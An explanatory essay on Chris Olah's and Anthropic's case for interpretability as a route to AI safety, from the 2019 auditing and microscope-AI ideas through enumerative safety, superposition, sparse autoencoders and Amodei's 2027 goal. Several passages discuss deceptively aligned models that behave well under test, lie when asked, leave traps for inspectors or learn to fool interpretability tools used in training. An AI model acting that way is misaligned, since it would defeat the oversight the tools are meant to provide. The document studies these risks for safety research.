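# Chris Olah's and Anthropic's case for interpretability as a route to AI safety

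## The 2019 account: auditing, design, feedback and microscope AI

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from the numbers inside a neural network, what computation the network performs. Chris Olah, who helped found the field, has argued since 2019 that it can make advanced AI safer, as has the team he later built at the AI company Anthropic.

Engineers build a neural network from many simple units (neurons) joined by adjustable connections (weights). An automatic procedure tunes the weights over millions of examples until the network can do a task such as recognising a dog or translating a sentence. Because no person wrote the rules the network follows, its makers can read every number in it and still not know how it does its job.

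For each input, every neuron in a network takes on a number, called its activation. A feature is a property that the network represents internally, such as "dog snout". A circuit is a group of connected features that carries out a step of the computation. For example, Olah's team found that image networks detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then merge the two. Looking inside a model is most attractive as a way to detect deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and tests in order to pursue other aims later. Good test results can't rule this out, because a deceptive model would produce them too.

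Olah spent four years at Google Brain, then led OpenAI's interpretability team, Clarity, until December 2020, when he left to help start Anthropic. In November 2019 the safety researcher Evan Hubinger set out Olah's case for safety in a post titled *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do more or less whatever people can.) Hubinger warned at the top that everything in the post was his own interpretation of Olah's views. In a comment, Olah called it a pretty accurate description and gave much of the credit for the ideas to colleagues. The post lists four ways interpretability could help, in Olah's order of importance.

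### Auditing

Olah most wanted interpretability to give developers a mulligan, golf's term for a free second shot. Before releasing a model, its developers use every tool they have to check what it learned. If it has learned a dangerous substitute for the intended goal, they discard it and train another. Ideally, they check throughout development rather than only just before release.

For this to work the tools have to catch problems reliably, without anyone getting lucky. Clarity measured its progress with an auditing game. One researcher tampers with a network so that, say, it classifies images containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. A second researcher gets the altered network and has to say exactly what changed, using interpretability tools alone and without looking at the network's mistakes. (Anthropic ran a version with a language model in 2025.)

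Hubinger adds a large caveat that the mulligan helps only as long as the model isn't actively trying to deceive the tools. That limits it to ordinary failures, where a model has learned the wrong thing but isn't trying to hide it. Those failures matter, but inspection has the most to offer over ordinary testing in cases of deceptive alignment, which the 2019 argument doesn't claim to cover. The auditing game doesn't cover them either, because the adversary is a human colleague and the network itself isn't trying to deceive the auditors.

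Another forum post, *Transparency and AGI safety* (January 2021), considered the extreme case in which developers could read everything a network knows. They might find that a system meant to run a paperclip factory had been learning about biological weapons, and refuse to switch it on. They could even stop training while a dangerous skill was still forming. A commenter objected that a competent system can come up with catastrophic plans after deployment. The post's author replied that once developers freeze the weights, the system can only plan with the knowledge already in them. The commenter answered that a model with no bioweapon feature might still put a weapon together from pieces that look harmless individually. The commenter seems right, because even a complete list of what a model knows would not show everything it can work out from that knowledge.

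By 2021 Olah was describing the mulligan as a fallback. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, he says the most ambitious outcome is to understand a powerful system completely. If that fails, researchers might understand one aspect of it, such as whether it is manipulating someone right now. If that fails too, they would catch problems "with some probability" and at least learn how common such problems become as systems get stronger.

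### Deliberate design and feedback on process

Machine learning mostly advances by trial and error, with researchers trying many changes and keeping those that raise the score. Olah hoped that they would instead understand why a model works, so that they could improve it on purpose and see how it might fail. He also expected their attitudes to change. People who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not realise what there is to worry about in a bigger one, but once they have seen a proper structural analysis, they notice when one is missing.

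The tools would have to guide engineers to better design changes than trial and error does. Olah acknowledged that they didn't. His example, in the comments under Hubinger's post, is InceptionV1, an image classifier in which the neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature all form in one specific place. That suggests adding neurons there to improve how well the model detects curvature. While his team was thinking this through, someone else added layers at random, tried a dozen other tweaks and got much better results.

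A related idea has done better recently. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports on models with a module of human-understandable concepts built in from the start, trained across three orders of magnitude of computing power. The largest had 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The module changed the rate at which performance improves with compute only by a small, fixed amount, and all four measures of interpretability improved with scale. But Olah hoped that understanding would come first and lead to better models, whereas here the designers give up a little performance to get understanding.

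Olah would also use the tools to give feedback during training. Developers normally reward a model for its output. With good tools, they could also reward it for how it reached that output, much as a teacher asks students to show their work. Hubinger also mentions model diffing, which systematically compares two models' concepts and would let an overseer follow how a model changes as it trains.

Feedback requires more of an interpretability tool than auditing does, because the tool's readings have to stay accurate while training pushes the model to improve them. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability", an earlier article by Olah and coauthors, warns in a passage Hubinger quotes that developers would be training the model "to look the way we want in our interface" and might end up fooled. The same concern reappeared in 2025 as a warning against training on interpretability signals. Feedback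 also conflicts with auditing, because a tool is a poor independent check on a model that developers have trained to satisfy it.

### Microscopes instead of agents

An agent is an AI system that takes actions in the world to reach goals. Olah complained that safety researchers talked about avoiding a race to the bottom but had accepted that someone would build agents. He wanted to keep open another possibility, in which researchers train a model only to predict data, never let it act, and study its internals to find out what it has learned. People, or some automated process, could then use that knowledge to decide what to do.

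Hubinger uses Google Translate to explain the difference between a tool and a microscope. In normal use, it is a tool that translates text. The microscope version would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge that Google Translate has implicitly learned, and a user might never ask it for a translation. Olah credited Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen with much of the thinking behind microscope AI, and Nick Cammarata with the term.

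Microscope AI requires more from interpretability tools than the uses above, because the user has to extract knowledge in a form that people can learn from, while an auditor only has to find a flaw. Even with good enough tools, the approach has a commercial problem. Olah largely agreed that agents would out-compete microscopes, so he mostly bet on the other routes. Hubinger could imagine microscopes being used anyway if the machine learning field changed its priorities, or if the leading AI coalition were so far ahead that it could stick with them for a while.

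Commenters asked what would make microscope AI safe. Steven Byrnes answered that it doesn't model the consequences of its own outputs, so it has no way to manipulate anyone. A commenter called Ofer pointed out that the model still has to be trained. If a model is a microscope because of how people use it after training, its safety has to come from the training procedure, and Byrnes agreed that nobody knew whether a safe one existed. An ambitious, misaligned system could in principle leave traps for the people who later read its memory, so only looking at a model is a weak guarantee of safety by itself.

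AI companies now instead deploy their models largely as agents that browse, write code and operate other software. Reviewing the post about a year later, Daniel Filan proposed Go as a test of the scientific half of the idea. Strong open-source programs had been around for a couple of years, he wrote, and players had learned a lot from watching their moves, but as far as he knew nobody had learned anything about Go from their internals.

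*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) provides a counterexample from chess. The researchers searched the activations of AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself, for directions that separate the lines of play it chooses from those it rejects. They treated each direction as a candidate concept and kept only those that were teachable, meaning that a weaker network could improve by studying examples, and new, meaning that they fitted AlphaZero's own games better than human ones. Four grandmasters then solved puzzles built around the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0 to 42%, 33 to 58%, 25 to 42% and 38 to 44%.

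All four players improved, which is encouraging, but the sample is tiny, and some of the gain may come from getting used to AlphaZero's style of play. The players also learned from worked examples, so they could pick up the concepts without anyone putting them into words. It is partly a matter of judgment whether this counts as reading the machine's knowledge or as coaching with very well-chosen examples. Schut and colleagues published the work in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2025.

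The closest example in biology to what Olah described is Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026). Goodfire, an interpretability company, examined Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model that can detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in blood. The disease data came from 81 people. The researchers split the model's activations into features and found that nine of them, all closely tied to fragment length, accounted for most of the diagnosis. Earlier work on Alzheimer's had pointed to chemical marks on the DNA, not to fragment length. The researchers therefore built a simple statistical model from fragment lengths alone and tested it on 25 people from a separate cohort. It scored 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.55 for a model using the chemical marks.

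The 95% confidence interval on that 0.78 runs from 0.56 to 0.95, so the true figure could be barely above chance. Goodfire also acknowledges a deeper limitation. The features explain what drives the model's prediction, which may be the disease or a quirk of how the samples were collected. The company fairly describes interpretability's contribution as "hypothesis triage".

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT*, extracted a working algorithm from a model of gene activity in single cells. The algorithm puts blood cells in order of development. Its ordering had a correlation of 0.439 with the known one, compared with 0.331 for the best rival method. Its results at sorting cells into types were mixed. Kendiukhov extracted it by training a small add-on against biologists' existing chart of blood development, so the result is more a better tool than a new biological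 finding.

In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) think such successes will stay patchy, because interpretability is "about interpreting the *model*, not the *world*". A model can predict very well without learning the causes, and microscope AI can't reveal what the model never learned. In their most striking example, Vafa and colleagues trained models on planetary orbits. The models predicted the paths accurately, but the researchers found no sign of Newton's mechanics inside them. The single-cell models have a similar limitation. Kendiukhov cites an earlier finding that only 6.2% of transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off, showed responses specific to the genes they regulate.

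This weakens the case for the more ambitious version of microscope AI. It does not affect Olah's more modest claim, made years earlier and quoted by Hubinger, that understanding a model means understanding the data it works on.

### Does interpretability get easier or harder as models get stronger?

All four routes need interpretability to keep up with the models. According to Hubinger, one of the biggest differences between Olah and many others in AI safety was that Olah thought very strong interpretability was possible. He pictured something like running a compiler backwards to turn a network into code that people can read. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, but it would be faithful to the model.

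In the comments under Hubinger's post, Wei Dai asked what "faithful" could mean here, since networks work with continuous quantities and code like the Linux kernel works in discrete steps. Gabriel Goh of the Clarity team offered a working definition in which the readable version is faithful if it can replace the original with no loss of accuracy. He added that people understand numerical algorithms well, and that Clarity was trying to produce such a version of a fairly sophisticated vision model.

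Olah also drew a curve of how interpretability changes with the strength of the model. It starts high, because people can read the coefficients of a simple statistical model. It drops for small neural networks, which in Olah's theory lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. Then it climbs as stronger networks form crisp concepts. His evidence for the climb was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. Around human level the curve falls again, as models use concepts that are still crisp but increasingly alien.

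If that is right, interpretability is useful up to AGI but perhaps not far beyond it. Ofer asked where AlphaGo Zero, a superhuman Go program, would fall on the curve. Olah said he could only speculate, but he expected the downward stretch to consist of abstractions that are extremely useful to anyone who can absorb them but take more and more effort to absorb. On that view, understanding never becomes impossible. Hubinger suspected that the drop comes from relying on unaided humans, and that people with AI assistance might avoid it.

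The predicted climb in interpretability has not held up well, at least in vision. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people images that strongly activate a given unit of a network and asked them to pick which of two new images would activate it more. Across more than 130,000 responses on nine models, no model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, which was Olah's example of a clear model.

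Two caveats apply to this result. First, Zimmermann and colleagues tested single units, and a network may represent several features in one unit (superposition), so it could contain clear concepts even if its individual units are hard to interpret. Second, their task was partly guessable. When Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the informative images with nearly useless ones in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, people still got 60% right on one of the models, where chance was 50%.

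Colin and colleagues fixed both problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates overlapping features, and asked people to click on the place in a new image where a feature would respond. Across six models and 377 participants, a conventionally trained model scored 86, while the four foundation models, trained more broadly for general use, scored between 71 and 80. Interpretability didn't correlate with capability on any benchmark, though with six models the study could only have detected a strong correlation. It did correlate with how local a feature's responses were and how well the model's broad categories matched human ones. Designers could aim for both of these properties, which don't come with scale.

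The downturn has less evidence behind it, and most of that comes from games. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human chess concepts, such as control of the centre, inside a network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected these concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50 to 65% in the deeper layers, which drive the stronger play. That looks like a drift away from human concepts within a single model. It doesn't show that people couldn't learn whatever replaced them, and the grandmasters' progress with AlphaZero's concepts suggests that they sometimes can.

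*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) addresses the same question for language models. It observes that most researchers look inside a model for ideas they already have, such as refusal or deception, and proposes looking first for the distinctions the model uses, then checking whether they translate into human concepts. If many don't, auditors who search for human concepts will miss things well before the top of Olah's curve.

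### Does this speed up AI?

People who understand a system can usually make it more powerful, so interpretability might hasten the arrival of the dangerous systems it is supposed to guard against. Olah accepted that it probably does speed up AI progress, but bet that the benefits outweigh the harms. According to Hubinger, his reasoning depends on whether design based on understanding can beat automated search for better models. If it can, AI advances faster, but towards systems that their builders understand. Otherwise, interpretability brings neither the acceleration nor that benefit, but it is still useful for auditing.

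A commenter called Raemon was suspicious of this argument because it seemed so clever. Raemon suggested that blind trial and error might never reach general intelligence, while partial understanding might be enough to build it but not to make it safe. Hubinger answered that evolution had reached general intelligence by blind search, and that a more transparent path is safer even if it is shorter. Rohin Shah thought Raemon's argument was the over-clever one, because in most of engineering people get things to do what they want by understanding them better. Olah replied that design by understanding was so far behind trial and error that safety would benefit well before capabilities did.

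Byrnes tried to separate the two effects, arguing that understanding what a particular trained model is doing helps safety, while understanding why one architecture works better than another mostly helps capabilities. Olah doubted that they stay separate. He had asked respected researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability, and almost all of them wanted it to tell them how to improve their models. He concluded that the field would take off once it could do that, "but that's also the point at which it helps capabilities". This creates a tension in his argument, because the change of culture he hoped for depends on interpretability helping to improve models, while his reply about timing assumes that this is far away.

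Ben Pace raised a different doubt, which nobody in the thread answered. Even if Olah's team could turn a network into readable code, the network might still be hard to make safe, just as a large program written without security in mind is hard to secure afterwards, even when you can read every line.

Filan questioned in his review whether the work could be done at all. A network may use concepts that people would find easy to understand, but those concepts may still be hard to extract, just as neuroscientists can't read simple human ideas off the wiring of a brain. Clarity's published results since 2019 did reveal something about how networks work inside, but the team had got them by inspecting neurons and weights by hand, and Filan didn't expect that to scale. Olah's general answer to such doubts was that in 2013 nobody expected to understand vision models even as well as people did by 2019.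 But in 2021 he told 80,000 Hours that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

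## Enumerative safety: checking every feature in a model

Reading a model of that size circuit by circuit was impractical. An audit of the 2019 kind also has a limit unrelated to size, because failing to find a problem doesn't show that there isn't one. From 2022 Olah's team at Anthropic worked towards a stronger guarantee, that a model would *never* behave in a certain way. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed this in a section on strategy near the end of the paper. Eight months later, Olah restated it in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) as a "north star" for the team's research.

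Developers would like to know that a model will never deliberately deceive anyone. Testing can't establish this, because a test measures average behavior on a sample of inputs, and the model may encounter others unlike any in the sample. Testing every input is impossible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows 10^500 different prompts of 100 tokens. But the model has to process all of them with the same set of features. If researchers had the complete list, they could examine each feature and draw a conclusion about every input. They might also catch problems that nobody had thought of, because they would check the whole list instead of searching for something in particular.

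In a footnote, Elhage and colleagues say that a full list of features would make it easy to check that a model has no "deceptive behaviour" feature, but that this is the wrong check. A model that understands people has to represent deception, if only to follow the plot of a novel. They would rather be able to say that none of the deception features takes part in circuits X, Y and Z. The list is therefore only a first step, and any guarantee has to come from the circuits that use the features.

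Neither text calls this "enumerative safety". The earliest easily traced use of the term is in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (September 2023), which credits the idea to Elhage and colleagues and describes it as "an ambitious dream". Olah called it "a vague, highly speculative idea" with a significant chance of not working.

### Five features in two dimensions

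If every neuron stood for one feature, listing the features would just mean listing the neurons. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap.

Elhage and colleagues showed that this happens in very small networks. Each network compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter list h = Wx, then estimates x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). W is a table of weights, b is a set of adjustable offsets (biases), and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network represents more features than it has dimensions when it includes the ReLU and the features are rarely active. Without the ReLU, it keeps only as many features as it has dimensions and drops the rest.

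When a network represents five equally important features in two dimensions, each feature becomes an arrow on a plane. The network adds together the arrows of the active features. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of the sum and that feature's arrow, which measures how far the two point the same way. When each feature is active 5% of the time, the tips of the trained arrows form a regular pentagon.

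Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, so if they have length 1 their dot product is 0.31. Arrows two steps apart have a dot product of -0.81. Suppose only feature A is on. The reading for A is 1, the readings for its two neighbours are 0.31, and the readings for the other two are -0.81. A bias of -0.31 cancels the neighbours' false readings, and the ReLU removes the negative ones. The bias also lowers A's reading to 0.69. The trained network's arrows are slightly longer than 1, which brings A's reading back up to the right value.

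Suppose A and C are both on, and B, which lies between them, is off. A and C partly cancel, so each has a value of 1 - 0.81 = 0.19. B gets 0.31 from each of them, for a value of 0.62. The bias then removes A and C, so B is the only feature that shows.

Sparsity makes such mistakes rare. If the five features are independent and each is on 5% of the time, two non-neighbours come on together, with nothing else, for about one input in a hundred. If each is on one time in a thousand, it happens about five times in a million. Language is full of rare features. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models have learned about several of the paper's own authors, whose names presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. For a network trained on average performance, representing more features is worth these rare mistakes, but a safety claim about every input has to cover them too.

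Superposition also prevents researchers from listing features by interpreting one neuron at a time. In the pentagon, neither of the two neurons means anything by itself. Researchers can't remove the features one at a time either, because removing A's direction also removes part of the others. If they knew all five directions, they could usually recover the five features from the two activations. Elhage and colleagues call any method that makes such a list possible a "solution to superposition".

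They expected superposition to carry over to real networks but were much less sure about the tidy geometry. Their caution seems right. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, reports that the shapes change with the training objective and the data, and that some quantities in real language models lie along curves instead of single directions. Nobody knows how common these exceptions are.

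### What sparse autoencoders found

One solution is to train a model without superposition, but Elhage and colleagues expected such a model to perform much worse. Much of the field instead tried to recover the directions from trained models, mainly with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder converts a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, then rebuilds the activations from that list. Its training penalises both bad reconstructions and large entries in the list, and the second penalty pushes most entries to zero on any given input. Each entry that is nonzero on some inputs is a candidate feature. Researchers label it by looking at the text that activates it most strongly.

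In May 2024 Anthropic applied this to one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then its mid-sized commercial model. The paper, reissued as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), describes features for unsafe code, bias, sycophancy, deception and power seeking. Turning these features up or down changed the model's output in the expected way, so they influenced the output rather than merely correlating with it.

The largest autoencoder had room for about 34 million features. About 65% of them never activated on a sample of ten million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million that did. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in 2025 that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the autoencoder's 34 million features could cover at most about 3% of them, and the active ones about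 1%.

Even a complete list of features would be far too long for people to read one entry at a time. Olah hoped that features would be organised. Vision models contain families of features that differ only in, say, orientation, and language models seemed to have neurons for "token X in language Y", which a reader could understand as one pattern with two variables. He also hoped that the same features would recur in different networks, a property called universality, so that work on one model would carry over to the next.

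If that fails, AI could examine the features. Olah thought there was a good chance this would matter a lot, but he wanted to avoid depending on it. If people use AI to check whether AI is safe, they need a reason to trust the checker, and the ways around that problem tend to make interpretability fail in the same situations as other safety methods. He was open to a compromise in which AI speeds up the work and people verify the important parts.

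### Where the inference is weak

A longer list of features could still be incomplete. Sparse autoencoders lose information because sparsity trades off against accurate reconstruction. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) roughly extrapolated that, with the autoencoders of the time, replacing a model's original activations with the reconstructions usually reduced its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. An inspector who approved every feature would therefore be approving something much weaker than the model people will use, and the features could leave out whatever makes the full model dangerous.

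It's also unclear what "complete" means. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford blog post, explains that the features wouldn't be uniquely determined even if the reconstruction were perfect. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small autoencoder might find those six features, while a larger one might list the nine combinations, such as "red triangle", as separate entries. With enough room, it could have an entry for every example. So the billion in Amodei's estimate may not be a fixed total.

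The plan also needs every behaviour that matters to involve features that people could find and understand. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, cites Lewis Smith's distinction between a weak claim, that networks represent *some* concepts as directions, and a strong one, that they represent *all* of them this way. The weak claim has plenty of evidence, but enumeration needs the strong one, and needs the directions to make sense to people. A chess program may prefer a move because a search through thousands of continuations scored it higher, without storing that reason anywhere. Bacteria behave much as if they had the goal of reproducing, but they have no representation of it. A language model might likewise mislead people through many small habits, none of which an inspector would label "deception". These analogies show only that language models could have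 behaviours without matching features.

Labeling features is also a problem because it relies on sampled inputs, which the plan was supposed to avoid. To label a feature "Arabic text", a researcher looks at a sample of inputs and guesses what they have in common, and this has to be repeated for every feature. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues similarly that the findings of more recent work depend on which prompts the researchers used, while safety depends on what models do with novel inputs.

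Labels can also fail on familiar material. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested whether features activate on new text that closely resembles their own top examples. Many features with clear labels often failed to activate, and on average the problem got worse as the autoencoders got larger. This makes enumeration harder, because using a larger autoencoder is the obvious way to find missing features, but it also tends to make the listed features less reliable.

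Even if the list were complete and every label were right, harmless features might still combine into harmful behaviour, as in the earlier objection about bioweapons assembled from innocent pieces. Thirty million features form about 450 trillion pairs, not counting larger groups. Olah's feature families would make these combinations easier to check if circuits are as well organised as features. Hewitt's experiments suggest that inspectors can't just add up the labels. Hewitt trained two steering vectors (patterns added to a model's activations to change its behaviour), each for a different task, but their sum pushed the model towards an unrelated third task. A single vector could also produce four different behaviours at four different strengths.

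Hewitt built the vectors to do this, so the result doesn't show how often a model's own features behave this oddly. Hewitt replies that nobody has a good test for which directions are natural. Anyone who wants a guarantee has to rule such combinations out.

Finally, researchers have to define "deliberately". Olah suggested that the claim might only need to cover deliberate failures, which would make it slightly easier to establish, but he admitted that it was very unclear how to capture the distinction. *Scaling Monosemanticity* cautions that the mere existence of deception features in Claude 3 Sonnet shouldn't change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, since a model can use the same knowledge to explain a lie, write one for a character or tell one to its user. To separate these cases, researchers would have to specify which circuits make a falsehood deliberate. Neither Elhage and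 colleagues nor Olah offers a way to identify those circuits.

Most of these limitations are tolerable for someone who only wants to find problems, because a partial list of features with mostly accurate labels may still turn up one that deserves investigation. They become a problem when inspectors find nothing and want to conclude that nothing is there.

### Was superposition the right diagnosis?

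In October 2026 Cammarata, one of Olah's early collaborators, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence that led them to give up on individual neurons. He and Olah had found the original example of superposition in InceptionV1, where the network seemed to spread a car feature across a set of dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He says InceptionV1's final layer was confusing because of the model's architecture and weak tools. In a model with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, he finds that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

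Cammarata's figures for language models are rougher. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he treats each sign as a separate "pole". In Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He attributes most of the apparent mixing of unrelated jobs to neurons that start with one idea and extend to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what counts as one job.

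*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that ordinary neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do. Cammarata's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through a model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Using AI-written descriptions of the neurons, a second model could distinguish passages that would activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is an easy comparison. The paper also reports that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

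In related work that Anthropic published on 23 November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the word "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts usually involve many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

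*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* provides evidence on the other side, reporting that individual neurons describe AlexNet less completely than combinations of neurons do. But AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so this may be another result of the messy early architectures that Cammarata describes.

A more telling reply is that larger models may use a smaller share of their neurons on each token and still leave an inspector with more neurons to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their error from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rises about twentyfold.

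Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests how both sides could be partly right. The dispute is about MLP neurons, which sit in blocks within each layer. Layers pass information to one another through the residual stream, a running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the stream, where there is more need for compression, but not in the neurons. That would fit the new findings, although the argument so far rests mostly on toy models.

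If the neurons are readable, the first step of enumeration gets easier, because the list of neurons already exists, has a definite length, and can be used without lossy reconstruction. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 MLP neurons each, or about 3.3 million poles at two per neuron. Automated labelling could handle that many, but it would raise Olah's worry about trusting the labeller. If 2 to 4% of the poles remain unexplained, that leaves 65,000 to 130,000. The descriptions also work best for strong activations, and both groups tested them on sampled text, while a guarantee has to cover weak activations and strange inputs as well.

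Readable neurons would help less with the later steps. Inspectors would still have to work out what millions of neurons do in combination and decide which combinations amount to deliberate deception. Shone and Dunlap aim at more modest uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they used an AI agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons, and found that these generally detect harmful text better than keyword searches do, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Ten days later, Lindsey confirmed in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its main effort away from taking models apart completely.

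## Amodei's 2025 essay and the 2027 target

The change came weeks before the start of 2027, the year by which Anthropic had hoped to find most of a model's problems by looking inside it. Amodei made that goal public in April 2025 in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which presented Olah's case to policymakers and rival companies and added the deadline.

### Why opacity matters

Amodei starts from a point he credits to Olah, that developers grow AI systems more than they build them, so nobody can say precisely why a model picks one word over another.

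Amodei traces several risks to this opacity. Developers can't predict when a model will act against their intentions, so they struggle to rule it out. Asking the model is little help if it might be lying, and he compares this to asking people whether they are terrorists. Opacity also keeps the debate about risk unsettled. He thought nobody in 2025 could catch a model "red-handed" in a power-seeking thought, which left only theoretical arguments that some people found compelling and others laughable.

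Misuse is hard to prevent for a similar reason. The only way to discover a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards, is to try it. Amodei suggests that developers who could see inside a model might systematically block all jailbreaks. This is his most ambitious claim, because it covers every possible input, and it faces the same difficulties as enumerative safety. Other benefits require a less complete understanding of the model. For example, lenders can't use an opaque model for mortgage decisions that the law requires them to explain, but a decent account of the main reasons might be enough.

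Amodei's optimism came largely from recent work on circuits. When someone asks Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to trigger "Austin". Researchers had traced only a small number of such circuits, by hand, and expected a model to contain millions. Amodei admitted a gap remained between these findings and practical value. He cited an early experiment aimed at closing it, in which some teams used interpretability tools to help find a flaw that colleagues had planted in a model.

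Amodei's long-term goal was a "brain scan" for AI models, a checkup very likely to reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks. He thought such scans would probably become a key part of how Anthropic tests its most capable models before deployment.

### A goal for 2027 and a bet on the 2030s

In his 2025 essay, Amodei says Anthropic's goal is to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He separately says he would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years of the essay, or by 2030 to 2035, interpretability will become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, which he calls a true "MRI for AI".

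Anthropic set the 2027 target for itself, and missing it would not refute the longer-term bet on interpretability. Anthropic could also meet the target without the bet succeeding, because a tool could detect most problems in 2027's models and still fail on much stronger ones, or miss the rare problems that matter most. "By 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year.

Under the longer forecast, the MRI may arrive too late, because Amodei thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If they did, the MRI would come three to nine years after them. Those were the earliest dates he thought possible, so the gap might be smaller, but he was worried enough to call the situation a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He also said the race is not all-or-nothing, since each advance in interpretability makes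 it easier to diagnose some problems.

To improve the odds, Amodei asked companies, academics and independent researchers to do more interpretability research, and singled out neuroscientists as people who might switch fields. He wrote that Google DeepMind and OpenAI should put more resources into it, and as an incentive warned them that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability.

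Amodei also asked governments for light rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and the public could see which were behaving responsibly. He opposed making these tests compulsory because the science was too young to know what a law should require.

The first two requests would speed up interpretability. Only the third, export controls on chips to China, would give researchers more time. Amodei expected that without controls the US and China would reach powerful AI at the same time, and neither would dare slow down. With a lead of one or two years, democracies could use part of it to improve interpretability before going further.

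If powerful AI could arrive in 2027, the earliest date Amodei gives, even a two-year delay would only move it to 2029, a year before the earliest date he gives for the MRI. His plan therefore depends on powerful AI arriving later than he feared, or on an incomplete MRI being good enough.

### Interpretability as the test set

In a footnote to the essay, Amodei says that ordinary alignment methods, such as rewarding answers that people prefer, should act as a training set, and interpretability as a test set. In machine learning, developers fit a model to the training set and check it on separate data, the test set. If they also train on the test set, a high score on it is no longer good evidence that the model works well. Similarly, a model might learn to appear aligned under the methods used to train it, so developers need a check that was not part of the training.

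Developers should be very hesitant to train a production model directly on the tools' output, because that destroys the tools' independence. They should also avoid consulting the tools too often during one production run and adjusting the training in response, because each consultation leaks a little information about the test into the training, though much more slowly than direct training does.

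The first rule conflicts with Olah's 2019 proposal to give models feedback on how they reach their answers, because Amodei wants to reserve interpretability for testing models rather than training them. His rule covers production models, so researchers could still try this kind of feedback in experiments. Developers might also train with one interpretability tool and save a different one for the final check. But both tools would read the same activations, so training a model to pass the first check might well make the second unreliable too.

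The second rule limits Amodei's medical comparison, in which developers scan a model, treat it and scan it again, as a doctor would to follow a patient's progress. Repeatedly adjusting and rescanning a model favours whatever passes the scan, including flaws the scan can't detect, whereas a tumour doesn't change shape to look healthy on the next scan.

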